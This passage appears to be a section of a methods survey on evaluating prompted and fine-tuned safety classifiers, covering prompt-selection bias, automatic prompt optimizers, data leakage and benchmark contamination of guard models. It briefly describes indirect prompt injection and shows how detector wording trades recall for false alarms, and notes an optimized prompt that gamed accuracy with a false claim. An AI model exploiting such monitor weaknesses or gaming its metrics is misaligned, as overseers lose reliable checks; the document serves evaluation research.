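Perez and colleagues argue that a classifier whose prompt was tuned on a large validation set should not be called "few-shot", since its builders could have trained on that set. They would compare it with ordinary supervised classifiers that had the same total number of labels. If a team has 200 labelled examples and uses 195 of them to choose a prompt containing the other five, it should compare the result with a probe or fine-tuned model that also had 200 labels. Comparing it with a probe that had only five would make prompting seem to need far fewer labels than it does.

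The multi-distribution setting would apply if the team chose its prompt format using public datasets of harmful requests, then added five examples of its own. This is legitimate, but the result depends on how closely the public datasets resemble the new task. Some researchers claim to have used no validation set. Perez and colleagues doubt such claims when the method is elaborate, because it is hard to see how anyone could have designed it without looking at validation scores.

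### Choosing a prompt with five examples

Perez and colleagues removed the extra labels to find out how much they had contributed. Their main test was LAMA, a benchmark in which a language model completes sentences such as "The birthplace of Dante was" with the right word. LAMA covers 41 kinds of fact, and earlier researchers had collected about 12 wordings for each. Perez and colleagues had to choose one wording using five labelled examples.

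"True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models" used leave-one-out cross-validation to choose prompts. The model received four labelled examples in its prompt, and the score was the probability it gave to the correct answer for a fifth. This was repeated with each example held out, and the scores were averaged over all 120 possible orders of the five. A second criterion, minimum description length, scored each example using only the examples that came before it.

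Perez and colleagues tested nine models with between 82 million and 175 billion parameters. On average, the wordings picked by cross-validation or minimum description length scored 5 to 7 percentage points below the wording with the best held-out accuracy. These wordings closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between an average wording and the best one. For most model sizes, cross-validation beat an average wording only about 56% of the time, and in about 27% of cases accuracy dropped by about 13%. They found a similar pattern on three classification tasks.

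ADAPET, a method for fine-tuning a language model on a few examples, used scores on a labelled validation set to choose settings such as when to stop training. When Perez and colleagues chose its hyperparameters using only the training examples, performance dropped by 2% to 10% across eight tasks.

The 5 to 7 points probably overstate how much the extra labels helped. The best wording seems to have been chosen and scored on the same 120 or so examples, so its score also has some selection bias. If 12 wordings were equally good, with 40% accuracy and a correlation of 0.75 between their scores, luck would add about 3.6 points to the best score. The wordings actually differed a good deal in quality, so luck added less than that, though still something.

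The figures also come from models released in 2019 and 2020, which were trained to continue text and had no special training in following instructions. Current models may depend less on the exact wording of a prompt, but five examples are still too small a sample to show which of two similar prompts is better.

### Optimizers that write the prompt

A person tuning a prompt by hand usually stops after a few dozen rewordings. Automatic prompt optimizers use a language model, which can propose and test many more. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) describes and tests two such optimizers, GEPA and SkillOpt.

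GEPA keeps a pool of candidate prompts. In each round it picks one, favouring prompts that do best on at least some of the validation examples. It runs that prompt on a few training examples and passes the full transcripts to a second language model, which proposes a revised prompt. If the revision does better than the original on those examples, GEPA scores it on the whole validation set and adds it to the pool. At the end it returns the prompt with the highest validation score.

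SkillOpt edits a "skill", a document of advice that goes in front of the task, and leaves the prompt unchanged. A second language model looks at successes and failures on training examples and proposes a few additions, deletions or replacements. SkillOpt accepts the changes only if the new version beats the best score so far on a separate selection set.

These gates use the same examples every time, so they are less strict than they look. SkillOpt tests its twentieth edit on the same selection set as its first, so an edit can pass only because it happens to suit those examples. GEPA uses its validation set to choose the final prompt, and also uses the results on individual validation examples to decide which prompts to develop further.

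In October 2026, Giummarra and colleagues ran both optimizers on two models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. The tasks were HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs, and MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The validation sets had 100 examples, except for SkillOpt on MATH-500, which had 50. The optimizers never used the test sets, which had 500 questions for HotpotQA and 250 problems for MATH-500.

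| Model | Task | Optimizer | Validation gain (points) | Test change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | HotpotQA | GEPA | +1.3 | −0.8 |
| DeepSeek | HotpotQA | SkillOpt | +0.8 | −6.2 |
| DeepSeek | MATH-500 | GEPA | +6.0 | +4.36 |
| DeepSeek | MATH-500 | SkillOpt | +6.0 | +0.4 |
| Qwen | HotpotQA | GEPA | 0 (kept the original prompt) | 0 |
| Qwen | HotpotQA | SkillOpt | +15.6 | −3.2 |
| Qwen | MATH-500 | GEPA | +5.05 | +7.6 |
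| Qwen | MATH-500 | SkillOpt | +6.0 | +3.6 |

(The SkillOpt rows use word overlap with the reference answer for HotpotQA and exact matches for MATH-500. The GEPA rows use a composite of correctness, format and completed calls, except that the last test change for GEPA, +7.6, counts exact matches. Its two figures therefore show the same direction, but their sizes are not comparable.)

SkillOpt and GEPA each raised DeepSeek's validation score on MATH-500 by 6.0 points, but GEPA's gain mostly held up on test data while SkillOpt's almost vanished. The number of candidates and the size of the validation set largely explain the difference. SkillOpt had scored 20 candidates on 50 problems, while GEPA had scored three on 100. Giummarra and colleagues simulated the gain each search would find if no candidate were truly better than the original prompt. They took the differences between the old and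 new prompts' scores on each problem, subtracted the average gain, flipped the signs at random, and kept the best result of 20 for SkillOpt and of three for GEPA. The median gain from luck alone was 6.2 points for SkillOpt, about what the expected-maximum formula gives. For GEPA it was 1.9 points, and only 5% of simulations exceeded 4.9. The simulation treats the candidates as independent, so it probably overstates the gain from luck somewhat.

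Luck on 100 questions is less likely to explain the largest reversal, from +15.6 to −3.2. SkillOpt's starting point scored 0.620 on the selection set, while the plain one-line prompt scored 0.82 on the test set, a gap of about six standard errors. The two starting points differed because SkillOpt adds a skill document to the prompt from the start. This document may have lowered the score, and the accepted edit may have recovered only part of the loss.

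Both tasks require free-form answers, so the study is only indirect evidence about classifiers. The successful prompt for DeepSeek on MATH-500 seems to have improved the form of the answers more than the mathematics. With it, 18 problems changed from being marked wrong to being marked right, and four changed the other way. On 12 of the 18, the model had previously reached its output limit without giving a readable answer, and on the other six it had given a correct answer in a notation that the scoring program rejected. A classifier with two labels has less room for this kind of improvement, although a better prompt could still reduce refusals and undecided answers. The main results also come from a single search for each combination of model, task and optimizer, so another search could have ended differently.

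### Classifiers tuned on two dozen examples

Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, applied a GEPA-style search to a real classifier for groundedness checking, which means deciding whether a text supports a claim. The classifier gives three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat the same claim and text, but instructs one to act as a skeptic, one as an advocate and one as a domain expert. A fixed rule combines their votes.

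The search tuned these instructions on 24 development examples. With two of the resulting versions, the classifier labelled 16 of the 24 correctly, compared with 15 for the original. On 120 held-out examples, one of the two scored 59.17% and the other 50.83%, while the original scored 53.33%. Choosing between the tied versions at random would therefore have given a 50% chance of replacing the original with a worse prompt.

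A tie on 24 examples is weak evidence that two versions are equally accurate, because the standard error at 67% accuracy is 9.6 points. The 8.34-point difference on the held-out set amounts to ten examples. According to Ji, the better version solved every example that any other tuned version solved, so all ten were in its favour. If the two versions had been picked in advance, chance would produce such a one-sided result about twice in a thousand times. But they were the best and worst of eight, and repeated runs of the original prompt alone varied by about 3.3 points. The better version's improvement over the original came entirely from seven examples on which the original had abstained.

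Results from a wider set of tasks are less discouraging. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) had GPT-5 rewrite the prompts of two smaller models for up to three rounds on five benchmarks. In the 17 runs that ended with a changed prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on validation data and 5.2 points on test data, so the test gain was about 66% of the validation gain. (Parts of the paper give 61%, but dividing the two averages gives 66%.) On multiple-choice questions from academic subjects, accuracy rose by 2.9 points on validation data and 2.6 on test data, while on the other benchmarks it rose by 15.0 and 8.9 points.

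One of the benchmarks is a yes-or-no classification task of deciding whether a statement counts as hearsay under US law. The optimizer had 25 working examples and 25 validation examples. For GPT-4o-mini, validation accuracy rose by 12 points and test accuracy fell by 2. For GPT-4.1 Mini, accuracy rose from 76% to 96% on the validation set and from 71.4% to 73.5% on the test set.

Picking the best of three equally good prompts on 25 examples would inflate the score by about 7 points, so selection alone probably doesn't explain a 20-point rise. From the second round on, the optimizer also received the validation examples that the last edit had fixed or broken, with their correct answers, so the validation set had in effect become training data. The test set, with 49 examples, is too small to show how much the prompt improved. The new prompt for GPT-4.1 Mini fixed seven examples and broke six,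 so the net change has a standard error of about 7 points. A real gain of 10 points is still possible, but a gain of 20 is unlikely.

Gains also shrank in a study with a much larger test set. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, used GEPA with 24 validation tasks to improve an AI system that writes reports with citations, not a classifier. Its score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.202 on the validation tasks but by only 0.079 on 500 test tasks. Two more searches with other random seeds raised the score by 0.290 and 0.147 on the validation tasks, and by 0.130 and 0.112 respectively on the test tasks. All three searches found a real improvement, but the validation scores exaggerated its size.

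### Wording as a hidden threshold

A prompted classifier that only answers yes or no has no numerical threshold to adjust, but changing the prompt's wording has much the same effect. For example, "flag anything suspicious" sets a lower bar than "flag only clear attacks". Fomin (2026) compared four prompts for a language model that judges whether an input contains an attack. On indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that an AI system will process, recall ranged from 11% to 93% across the prompts, and the false-positive rate rose with it from 1.4% to 18.9%.

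These four prompts would all appear in a results table as "zero-shot language model". Changing the wording probably did more than shift the decision threshold. If the scores behind the answers followed two bell curves of equal width, one for each class, the strictest prompt would have an AUROC of about 0.75 and the most permissive about 0.95.

The best prompt depends on the mix of attacks and harmless inputs. On a validation set with equal numbers of each, the permissive prompt would be about 87% accurate and the strict one 55%. If only 1% of inputs were attacks, then among 10,000 inputs the permissive prompt would catch 93 of the 100 attacks and raise about 1,870 false alarms, while the strict one would catch 11 and raise about 140. The strict prompt would now be more accurate, at about 98% compared with 81%. A team that tunes wording for accuracy on balanced data is therefore also setting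 the false-alarm rate, without realizing it.

An automatic optimizer can exploit the mix in the same way. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed an unusually successful prompt for logic puzzles about liars and truth-tellers. The correct answer is occasionally "unknown", but the prompt falsely stated that every puzzle has a definite answer. This raised accuracy because the model was usually wrong when it answered "unknown". The gain would persist on fresh puzzles from the same source, but would disappear in an application where undecidable puzzles are common.

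### Small average effects and large selected ones

Social scientists increasingly use prompted classifiers to label texts, for instance by political position, and then test hypotheses on the labels. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) examines how the choice of model and prompt affects the conclusions. The researchers used 18 language models to repeat 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies, then tested 2,361 hypotheses on the labels. Even with the strongest models, the labels led to a wrong conclusion for about one hypothesis in three.

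They found that prompt wording accounted for less than 1% of the explained variance in accidental errors. Yet in 94.4% of cases where there was no real effect, a researcher could manufacture a statistically significant one by picking a suitable model and prompt.

The variance figure applies to researchers who choose one reasonable wording and accept the result. On average, another reasonable wording would have given them much the same risk of error. The 94.4% applies to someone who can try many combinations of model and wording and keep the most convenient result, so they need only one false effect. If each combination had an independent 5% chance of producing a false effect, 56 combinations would be enough to reach about 94.4%. If labelling errors raised the chance to 30%, eight would be enough.

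Effects in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. A wording that makes a model label more texts as hostile may create a false effect in one study and hide a true one in another. Its average influence on the error rate is then close to zero, but a researcher who wants a particular result can still choose the wording that produces it.

People who build classifiers and pick the prompt with the highest accuracy are in a similar position, even if they mean no harm. Even if rewording rarely matters much, they can still report an inflated score after trying 50 wordings on 100 examples. Although the average effect is small, rewording can also have a large effect in single cases, as Fomin's four prompts show.

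### How much room a prompt has to overfit

There is good reason to expect prompts to overfit less than fine-tuned models or probes. Fine-tuning can adjust billions of weights and a probe has thousands, which is enough to fit chance patterns in a small dataset. A short instruction in ordinary English can fit far fewer of these patterns, because only a tiny fraction of all possible 20-word strings are sensible instructions for the task.

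Learning theory can express this as an upper limit on the true error, known as a generalization bound. In a simple form, for one prompt and $m$ labelled examples, it is

$$R \le \hat{R} + \sqrt{\frac{-\ln P + \ln(m/\delta)}{2m}}$$

where $R$ is the true error, $\hat{R}$ the error on the $m$ examples, and $P$ the probability that a language model gives the prompt before anyone consults those examples. The bound holds with probability $1-\delta$. Since the probabilities of all prompts add up to 1, only a few prompts can be very probable, and a search among them is like a search through a short list. An improbable prompt has a large $-\ln P$ and receives a weaker guarantee.

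Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, tested bounds of this kind on a hate speech classifier. They computed $P$ with a language model given a short description of the task, which makes suitable prompts more probable. An optimizer that minimised the bound produced the prompt "Is this hate speech?". This prompt had an error of 13.1% on the tuning examples and 11.2% on test data. The bound of 46.8% held, but it was only slightly below the 50% error expected from tossing a coin.

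Optimizing for accuracy alone produced a 30-word prompt that listed protected characteristics and possible intentions. It had the lowest tuning error, 8.7%, but a test error of 14.1%. The bound for this prompt exceeded 100%, so it guaranteed nothing. The longer, more specific prompt looked better during tuning and did worse on the test, as expected from the argument, though the comparison involves one dataset and a handful of prompts.

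Melcer and colleagues tested directly for overfitting and found none. They ran an optimizer for 100 steps on 30 training questions, so it processed every question ten times. Accuracy on the training questions was about the same at the end as after the first pass. When they supplied consistently wrong answers, the optimizer did not find prompts that reproduced them. Melcer and colleagues suspect that optimizers mostly find general advice, such as reasoning step by step or answering concisely, and rarely find advice specific to a single question.

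Prompts can store specific answers. In Lumer and colleagues' study, nearly half of the winning prompt was a list of training questions with their answers. The list did not measurably improve the score, even on those questions, possibly because the system found most of the answers without it and much of the score depended on citations. Lumer and colleagues attribute the gap between validation and test scores to selection on a small, noisy sample, not to the list. By contrast, when Mitra and Mahmud deliberately gave their optimizer the test examples as feedback, accuracy on those examples was 95.3%, compared with 73.4% when they withheld them.

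The argument from short prompts is therefore strongest for a brief, natural instruction that someone tuned on at least a few hundred examples. It is weaker for prompts found by automatic search, which can be very long. The two winning prompts in the study by Lumer and colleagues totalled about 3,600 words. Even when prompts are short, trying many of them on a small sample can lead to choosing one that scored well by chance. By the simple formula, with $\delta$ at 0.1, "Is this hate speech?" could have a true error up to 28 points above its tuning error on 160 examples. On the team's 40 validation prompts, the gap could be up to 54 points.

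## How test examples leak into training, preprocessing and pretraining

A team that builds one classifier and tests it once has no selection bias, because it has no scores to choose between. Its score can still be far too high if test prompts, or closely related prompts, were used to build the classifier. Leakage is information that reaches the classifier during its construction and makes the test easier than the use the score is meant to predict. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, describe it as a spurious relationship between inputs and outcome that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or prepared their data. The relationship is absent from the cases they want to draw conclusions about, so the score is usually too high.

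A larger test set reduces selection bias, but it doesn't reduce the error from leakage if the share of leaked prompts stays the same. Fresh examples remove that error only if they are unrelated to the training data. Selection bias and leakage overlap when test labels guide a choice. For example, using all 200 prompts to pick the most useful activations is a selection among thousands of candidates, and Kapoor and Narayanan count it as leakage.

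### Eight types

Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types. The examples below apply them to the team's monitor for harmful requests.

| Type of leakage | Example from text classification |
|---|---|
| No test set | The team reports the probe's accuracy on its own training prompts |
| Preprocessing on training and test data together | The team copies its rare harmful prompts to balance the classes, then splits the data |
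| Feature selection on training and test data together | The team finds the words that best separate the classes in all 200 prompts, then splits |
| Duplicates | The same prompt, collected from two websites, ends up in both sets |
| Illegitimate features | The input includes a moderator's note, which exists only after someone has judged the message |
| Temporal leakage | The team trains on this year's attacks, tests on last year's, and claims to catch future ones |
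| Dependence between training and test examples | Turns of one conversation end up in both sets |
| Sampling bias in the test set | The team drops every prompt that its annotators disagreed about |

Earlier work did not count the last type, sampling bias, as leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) acknowledge this in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, the published version of their paper, but include sampling bias because, like the other types, it creates spurious correlations and inflates scores.

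Their 2022 preprint collected 20 reviews of research in 17 fields and counted 329 papers with errors. The published version counted 294, still in 17 fields. The latest count, dated May 2024 on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* page, is 648 papers in 30 fields, from 41 reviews. Stricter counting probably explains the drop from 329 to 294. For one review of 62 radiology papers, the preprint counted all 62 and the 2024 table counts 16.

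These totals don't show how common leakage is, because they come from reviewers who were looking for errors. One review of legal research accounts for 156 of the 648 papers. Among the reviews that state how many papers they examined, the share affected ranges from 15% to 100%. Kapoor and Narayanan treat their total as a lower bound because most reviewers read the papers but not the code.

They also reanalysed research on predicting civil wars. Of the twelve papers that tested their predictions on held-out data and shared complete code and data, four contained leakage. These four were also the only ones that claimed complex models beat logistic regression. One had filled in missing values using training and test data together, two had misused a dataset with filled-in values, and one had used inputs that were proxies for civil war. After correction, the complex models did no better than logistic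 regression in three of the papers. In the fourth, their lead in AUROC fell from 0.14 to 0.01.

Leakage had affected the logistic regressions too, so it must have helped the complex models more. Comparing a fine-tuned model with a linear probe on leaky data can likewise overstate the fine-tuned model's advantage, because the more flexible classifier can usually make more use of whatever leaked. Kapoor and Narayanan could not have found any of the four errors by reading the papers alone.

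### Splitting related examples at random

A random split is safe only if the examples are unrelated, and text datasets often contain groups of related examples. Public prompt collections contain prompts copied from one another. A team short of data may ask a language model to write several wordings of each request. If each turn of a conversation is made into an example that includes the turns before it, each example repeats most of the previous one's text.

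Suppose the team's 200 prompts are really 40 requests, 20 harmful and 20 benign, each in five wordings. The team splits them at random into 60 training, 40 validation and 100 test prompts, with equal numbers of each class. A test prompt has four siblings among the 99 other prompts of its class, and 30 of those 99 are in the training set. The chance that none of the four siblings is among the 30 is

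$$\frac{69}{99}\cdot\frac{68}{98}\cdot\frac{67}{97}\cdot\frac{66}{96} \approx 0.23$$

so 77% of the test prompts have a sibling in the training set. A classifier that only memorises can copy the sibling's label in those cases and guess in the rest. In a grouped split, all five wordings of a request go into the same set, and memory is useless.

| | Random split | Grouped split |
|---|---|---|
| Test prompts with a sibling in training | 77% | 0% |
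| Score of a classifier that only memorises | 88.5% | 50% |
| Score of a classifier that is 80% accurate on new requests and also memorises | 95.4% | 80% |

If a share $d$ of the test examples have relatives in the training set and the true accuracy on new examples is $a$, the score can be too high by at most $d(1-a)$. It is that much too high when the classifier gets every related example right. In real datasets, $d$ can be large. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) reports that in one public collection of brain scans, 460 of 1,600 test images (28.8%) had a near-twin in the training set. In a second public collection of brain scans, 22.3% of the test images were identical to a training image byte for byte, and 65.7% were near-duplicates. A set of chest X-rays used as a control had none. With $d$ at 28.8%, the inflation is at most 5.8 points for a classifier with a true accuracy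 of 80%, but only 0.9 points for one with 97%. A high rate of duplicates therefore proves that the split is faulty, but the score may be only slightly inflated.

Datasets for detecting deception often contain an honest and a deceptive answer to the same question. These two answers have opposite labels, so a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example would score below chance on a random split. If the dataset has several answers of each kind per question, a random split is more likely to raise the score. A probe can learn from the training set that "Sydney" is the deceptive answer to a question about Australia's capital, then classify the same answer correctly in the test set without having learned anything general about deception.

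The right level of grouping isn't always obvious. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) measured the overlap between training data and several benchmarks of tissue images, both by patient case and by the institution that supplied the tissue. The overlap by institution was higher throughout, even where removing shared cases seemed to have worked. Similarly, a team could keep all wordings of a request together and still have prompts from the same website or author in both the training and test sets.

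Whether dependence between training and test examples counts as leakage also varies with the claim. Kapoor and Narayanan make an exception for claims about data with the same dependence. If a company retrains its monitor every week on labelled messages from its regular users, it can fairly test the monitor on later messages from those users. That score is weak evidence of how well the monitor works on messages from new users.

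### Preprocessing before the split

Leakage through preprocessing is easy to miss because the training and test sets look separate. Suppose each prompt has 4,096 activations that are pure noise, so no probe can do better than 50%. A team computes each activation's correlation with the label across all 200 prompts, both training and test, and keeps the 20 strongest. These correlations have a standard error of about 0.07, so the 20 strongest of 4,096 will average about 0.22 by chance.

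The team then splits its data. The lucky correlations hold in the test set as well, because the team used the test prompts to find them. Simply adding up the 20 activations, each with the sign of its correlation, would classify about 84% of the test prompts correctly. If the team had chosen the activations on its training prompts alone, the test score would average 50%. (Real activations are correlated with one another, so 20 of them would usually carry less luck than this.)

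Filtering can remove difficult examples from the test set. If 20 of the 100 test prompts are borderline cases and the monitor classifies half of those and 87.5% of the others correctly, its accuracy is 80%. Dropping the borderline prompts because annotators disagreed about them raises its accuracy to 87.5%, even though users will still send such prompts. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study of autism diagnosis that left out borderline cases in the same way. Removing duplicates before the split also uses all the data, but it prevents leakage.

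Scaling is a milder case. Before training a probe, engineers often subtract each activation's average and divide by its standard deviation. If they compute these statistics on all 200 prompts, the test prompts influence the probe slightly, but no test label does. *Evaluating the fairness of task-adaptive pretraining on unlabeled test data* (Dubey, 2024) quotes a standard textbook that allows preprocessing before the split if it uses no labels. It also cites Moscovich and Rosset, who found in 2022 that such preprocessing can still bias the score in either direction. They wanted more research on small samples with many measurements per example, which is the situation when a probe is trained on 60 prompts.

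### Contamination: the text or the label

A team can control how it splits its own data, but it did not choose the data used to train its language model. Contamination occurs when that data, or the training data of a ready-made classifier, included test examples or their labels.

The effect of leaked test inputs depends on whether their labels leaked too. A model trained on both could learn the answers to the test, while a model trained on the inputs alone only becomes more familiar with the texts. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) describes a search of C4, a large collection of web text for training language models, for the test inputs of GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. The search found between less than 2% and more than 50% of the inputs, depending on the task, but no cases where labels had entered C4 with datasets posted online. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination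 in Large Language Models* (2024) uses the word "contamination" only if the leaked information gives a signal for the correct label of at least one test example.

Efforts to improve training data can increase contamination. Developers often score web pages with a quality classifier and keep only the highest-scoring ones. *Gaperon* (2025) mixed benchmark examples into a large set of documents and found that some quality classifiers ranked them near the top. If a developer keeps the top 5% of documents and all the benchmark examples are among them, the examples' share of the data rises 20-fold. *Gate AI* (2026), a company's report on its attack detector, says the public datasets of prompt injections are almost certainly in the pretraining data of every modern detector. This is plausible, but the report does not measure it or say how much having seen the texts would raise a score.

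In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) trained a Polish content-safety classifier on about 26,000 texts, mostly from public datasets, then searched that pool for the texts of six benchmarks. The pool contained 899 of the 900 texts in the PL-Guard benchmark, because PL-Guard's test set had been included as an ordinary source of training data. Three more benchmarks partly overlapped with the pool, including an adversarial version of PL-Guard, with 765 of its 900 texts. Górski and colleagues point out that careful annotation made PL-Guard attractive both as a test and as training data, so good benchmarks may be especially at risk of leakage.

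The classifier's F1 for unsafe text on PL-Guard was 0.997. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged texts that are unsafe, and recall, the share of unsafe texts that are flagged.) On four other benchmarks, after Górski and colleagues removed the overlapping texts, F1 was between 0.56 and 0.67. Memorisation doesn't explain the whole difference, because the benchmarks define harm differently. In one of them, the harmless class consists of social media posts full of profanity, and the classifier wrongly flagged 85.5% of these. Retraining it without the PL-Guard texts would show how much memorisation raised its PL-Guard score.

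### Looking for contamination

The most direct check for leakage is to search the training data for the test examples, as Górski and colleagues did. This requires access to the training data, and they could not do it for the competing classifiers in their comparison. Their search looked for exact matches, ignoring capitalization and spacing, so it would have missed reworded texts. They warn that it could have missed near-duplicates, because one of the benchmarks comes from the same corpus as 38% of their validation data.

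*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) lists several forms of contamination that leave no matching text to find. A model may have trained on material later used to build the benchmark, or on data from after the event it is supposed to predict. For example, a classifier that predicts which posts moderators will remove could be recalling later news reports of the removals. The paper also lists new examples that follow a familiar pattern, but that problem is closer to a shortcut, since no test example has leaked.

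Other methods examine the model's behaviour. In 2024, Oren and colleagues published a test that uses the order of the examples in a dataset. A model that never trained on the dataset should assign the published order no higher probability than a shuffled one. If it assigns the published order a clearly higher probability, it has probably trained on the dataset.

A negative result from such a test is weak evidence, because the model may have been trained on the examples in another order, in translation, or too rarely for the test to detect. Similarly, a search that finds no exact copies doesn't rule out translated or otherwise altered ones. Many ready-made safety classifiers, often called guard models, also output only a label, so they can't be prompted to recite a dataset.

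A positive result doesn't prove that the score is inflated, either. Dubey applied this test to a language model trained on a test set's texts but not its labels. The test indicated contamination, with a p-value of 0.015, compared with 0.33 for a model trained on other texts from the same source. But the contaminated model's accuracy was not measurably inflated.

### What a drop on new prompts proves

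When a guard model's training data are secret, researchers often compare its score on public prompts with its score on new ones. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, did this for ten guard models, using 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B scored 91.0% on the public prompts and 33.8% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest gap, 6.5 points. Young suggests that contamination may explain the gaps but acknowledges that the study cannot prove it.

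The two sets differ in their mix of classes. About 62% of the public prompts are harmful (800 of 1,300), but 93% of the new ones are (135 of 145). A model that lets most things through scores well on benign prompts and badly on harmful ones, so its accuracy drops on the new set even if the new prompts are no harder. If a model classifies a share $B$ of benign prompts and a share $H$ of harmful prompts correctly in both sets, the gap will be

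$$(B-H)\left(\frac{500}{1300}-\frac{10}{145}\right) \approx 0.316\,(B-H)$$

The last column of the table applies this formula to each model's overall accuracy on benign and harmful prompts. Young gives separate scores for nine of the ten models.

| Guard model | Public prompts | New prompts | Gap (points) | Gap expected from the class mix alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | 5.0 |
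| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 | 2.1 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | 23.8 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 | 20.1 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | 3.4 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 38.6 | 15.6 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 40.6 | 14.2 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 2.9 |

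The class mix explains nearly the whole gap for LlamaGuard-3-8B and most of it for ShieldGemma-9B and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, but almost none of Qwen3Guard's 57-point gap. Chance can't explain that gap either, since the margin of error on 145 prompts is about 8 points.

A more serious rival explanation is that the new prompts are harder. They disguise their harmful purpose more than the public ones, and Young acknowledges a possible bias towards styles of attack that seemed likely to succeed. No model scored above 51% on them. Gaps of tens of points are also not unusual between public sources of prompts. Averaged over all models, the error rate was 9% to 28% on the categories of JailbreakBench, a standard benchmark of harmful and harmless requests, but 55% and 57% on two other public collections.

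The small gaps are not good evidence of a clean training set. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B scored only 56% on the public prompts, so its score had little room to fall. It and LlamaGuard-3-1B, which had the next smallest gap, each wrongly flagged about a third of the benign prompts. All the other models wrongly flagged 12% or fewer. Frequent flagging helps a model's score on the new prompts because most of them are harmful. A model that flagged every prompt would have scored 93% on the new prompts and 62% on the public ones.

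Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026), in *GuardNet*, report an even larger drop. A detector called protectai-v2 had an F1 of 1.000 on 50 synthetic prompts and 0.000 on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench. They call this evidence of memorisation, because the synthetic prompts overlap with public data and JailbreakBench appeared after the detector's release. However, they did not measure the overlap. They suggest only that the language model that wrote the 50 prompts may have reproduced publicly known attacks.

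An F1 of zero means that the detector caught none of the harmful requests. Its AUROC was 0.600, so it still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones slightly more often than chance, and a lower threshold would have caught some. Neves and colleagues present the zero as the best F1 over all thresholds, which can't be right, because half the JailbreakBench prompts are harmful and flagging everything would give an F1 of 0.667. The task had also changed, since the detector's developers built it to find prompt injections and JailbreakBench consists mostly of plain requests. An injection detector could fail to flag these even if it had memorised nothing.

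Young counts JailbreakBench among the public prompts that guard models may have memorised, while Neves and colleagues use it as the unseen test. Whether a benchmark is new to a classifier depends on when that classifier's developers collected their data, so a label such as "public" or "unseen" can't apply to all classifiers.

### A comparison that would decide it

A fair comparison needs seen and unseen prompts that are otherwise alike, and random assignment can provide them. The makers of a new benchmark could write 2,000 prompts, publish a random half with labels, and keep the other half secret. The halves would then differ only by chance in authorship, difficulty and class mix. If a guard model trained after publication does better on the published half, exposure to those prompts is the likely reason. To check the split, the makers could test models from before publication, which should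 do equally well on both halves.

*Data Contamination* (2022) describes a controlled version of this design. The researchers added half of a labelled test set to a language model's pretraining data, fine-tuned the model on a separate training set, and compared its performance on the two halves. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) reports a related experiment that separates the effect of the test texts from that of their labels. The researchers trained a small model from scratch three times, once on ordinary data, once with the test texts added, and once with both the texts and their labels added.

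With 1,000 prompts in each half and an accuracy around 85%, the difference between the halves has a standard error of 1.6 points, so an inflation of 5 points would be clear. With 145 prompts in each half, the standard error would be 4.2 points, and a 5-point difference could easily be due to chance. Writing new prompts to resemble the old ones is a weaker substitute because the new ones may be harder, as Recht and colleagues concluded about their rebuilt image benchmarks.

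Randomly splitting prompts into a published half and a secret half doesn't expose every kind of overfitting. A guard model that learned the general style of the published half would do equally well on the secret half, because both have the same style. Detecting this requires prompts written by other people, but then differences in difficulty become a problem again.

### Test texts without labels

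Some benchmarks publish their test texts and keep only the labels secret. RAFT, a benchmark for few-shot classification, encourages entrants to train language models on its unlabelled test texts before fine-tuning them on 50 labelled examples. Other researchers have criticised results obtained this way as unfair.

Dubey measured the effect on 25 text classification tasks. For each task, Dubey first trained BERT and GPT-2 on either the unlabelled test texts or the same number of other texts from the same source, then on 50 or 100 labelled examples. Training on the other texts raised accuracy by 2 to 6 points on average, compared with no extra training. Using the test texts instead changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +0.5 points, with no consistent direction. Mistral 7B, a newer and larger model, showed no inflation in a zero-shot version of the experiment.

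Dubey repeated the experiment on 20 to 100 random samples per task. The repetition matters for a null result because, with only one sample per task, the analysis would have found a significant bias in one direction or the other 47% of the time. The study did not cover test texts that appeared in a large model's original pretraining data, or methods that give the test texts provisional labels and train on those labels.

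Whether the 2 to 6 points are legitimate depends on how the monitor will be used. If a company can collect its users' messages and train on them without labels, the monitor will have the same advantage in use. If it can't, or if next month's messages will be different, the score overstates how well the monitor will work. Dubey makes a similar point about comparing two models when only one has trained on a benchmark's texts. That model may be better only on similar texts.

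Dubey also did not examine what happens when people read the test texts. A builder who reads 100 unlabelled prompts can usually tell which are harmful and write an instruction that covers exactly those. A capable language model that revises the instruction after reading the test prompts can do the same, because it can supply the missing labels.

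## Probes on model activations: many choices and few examples

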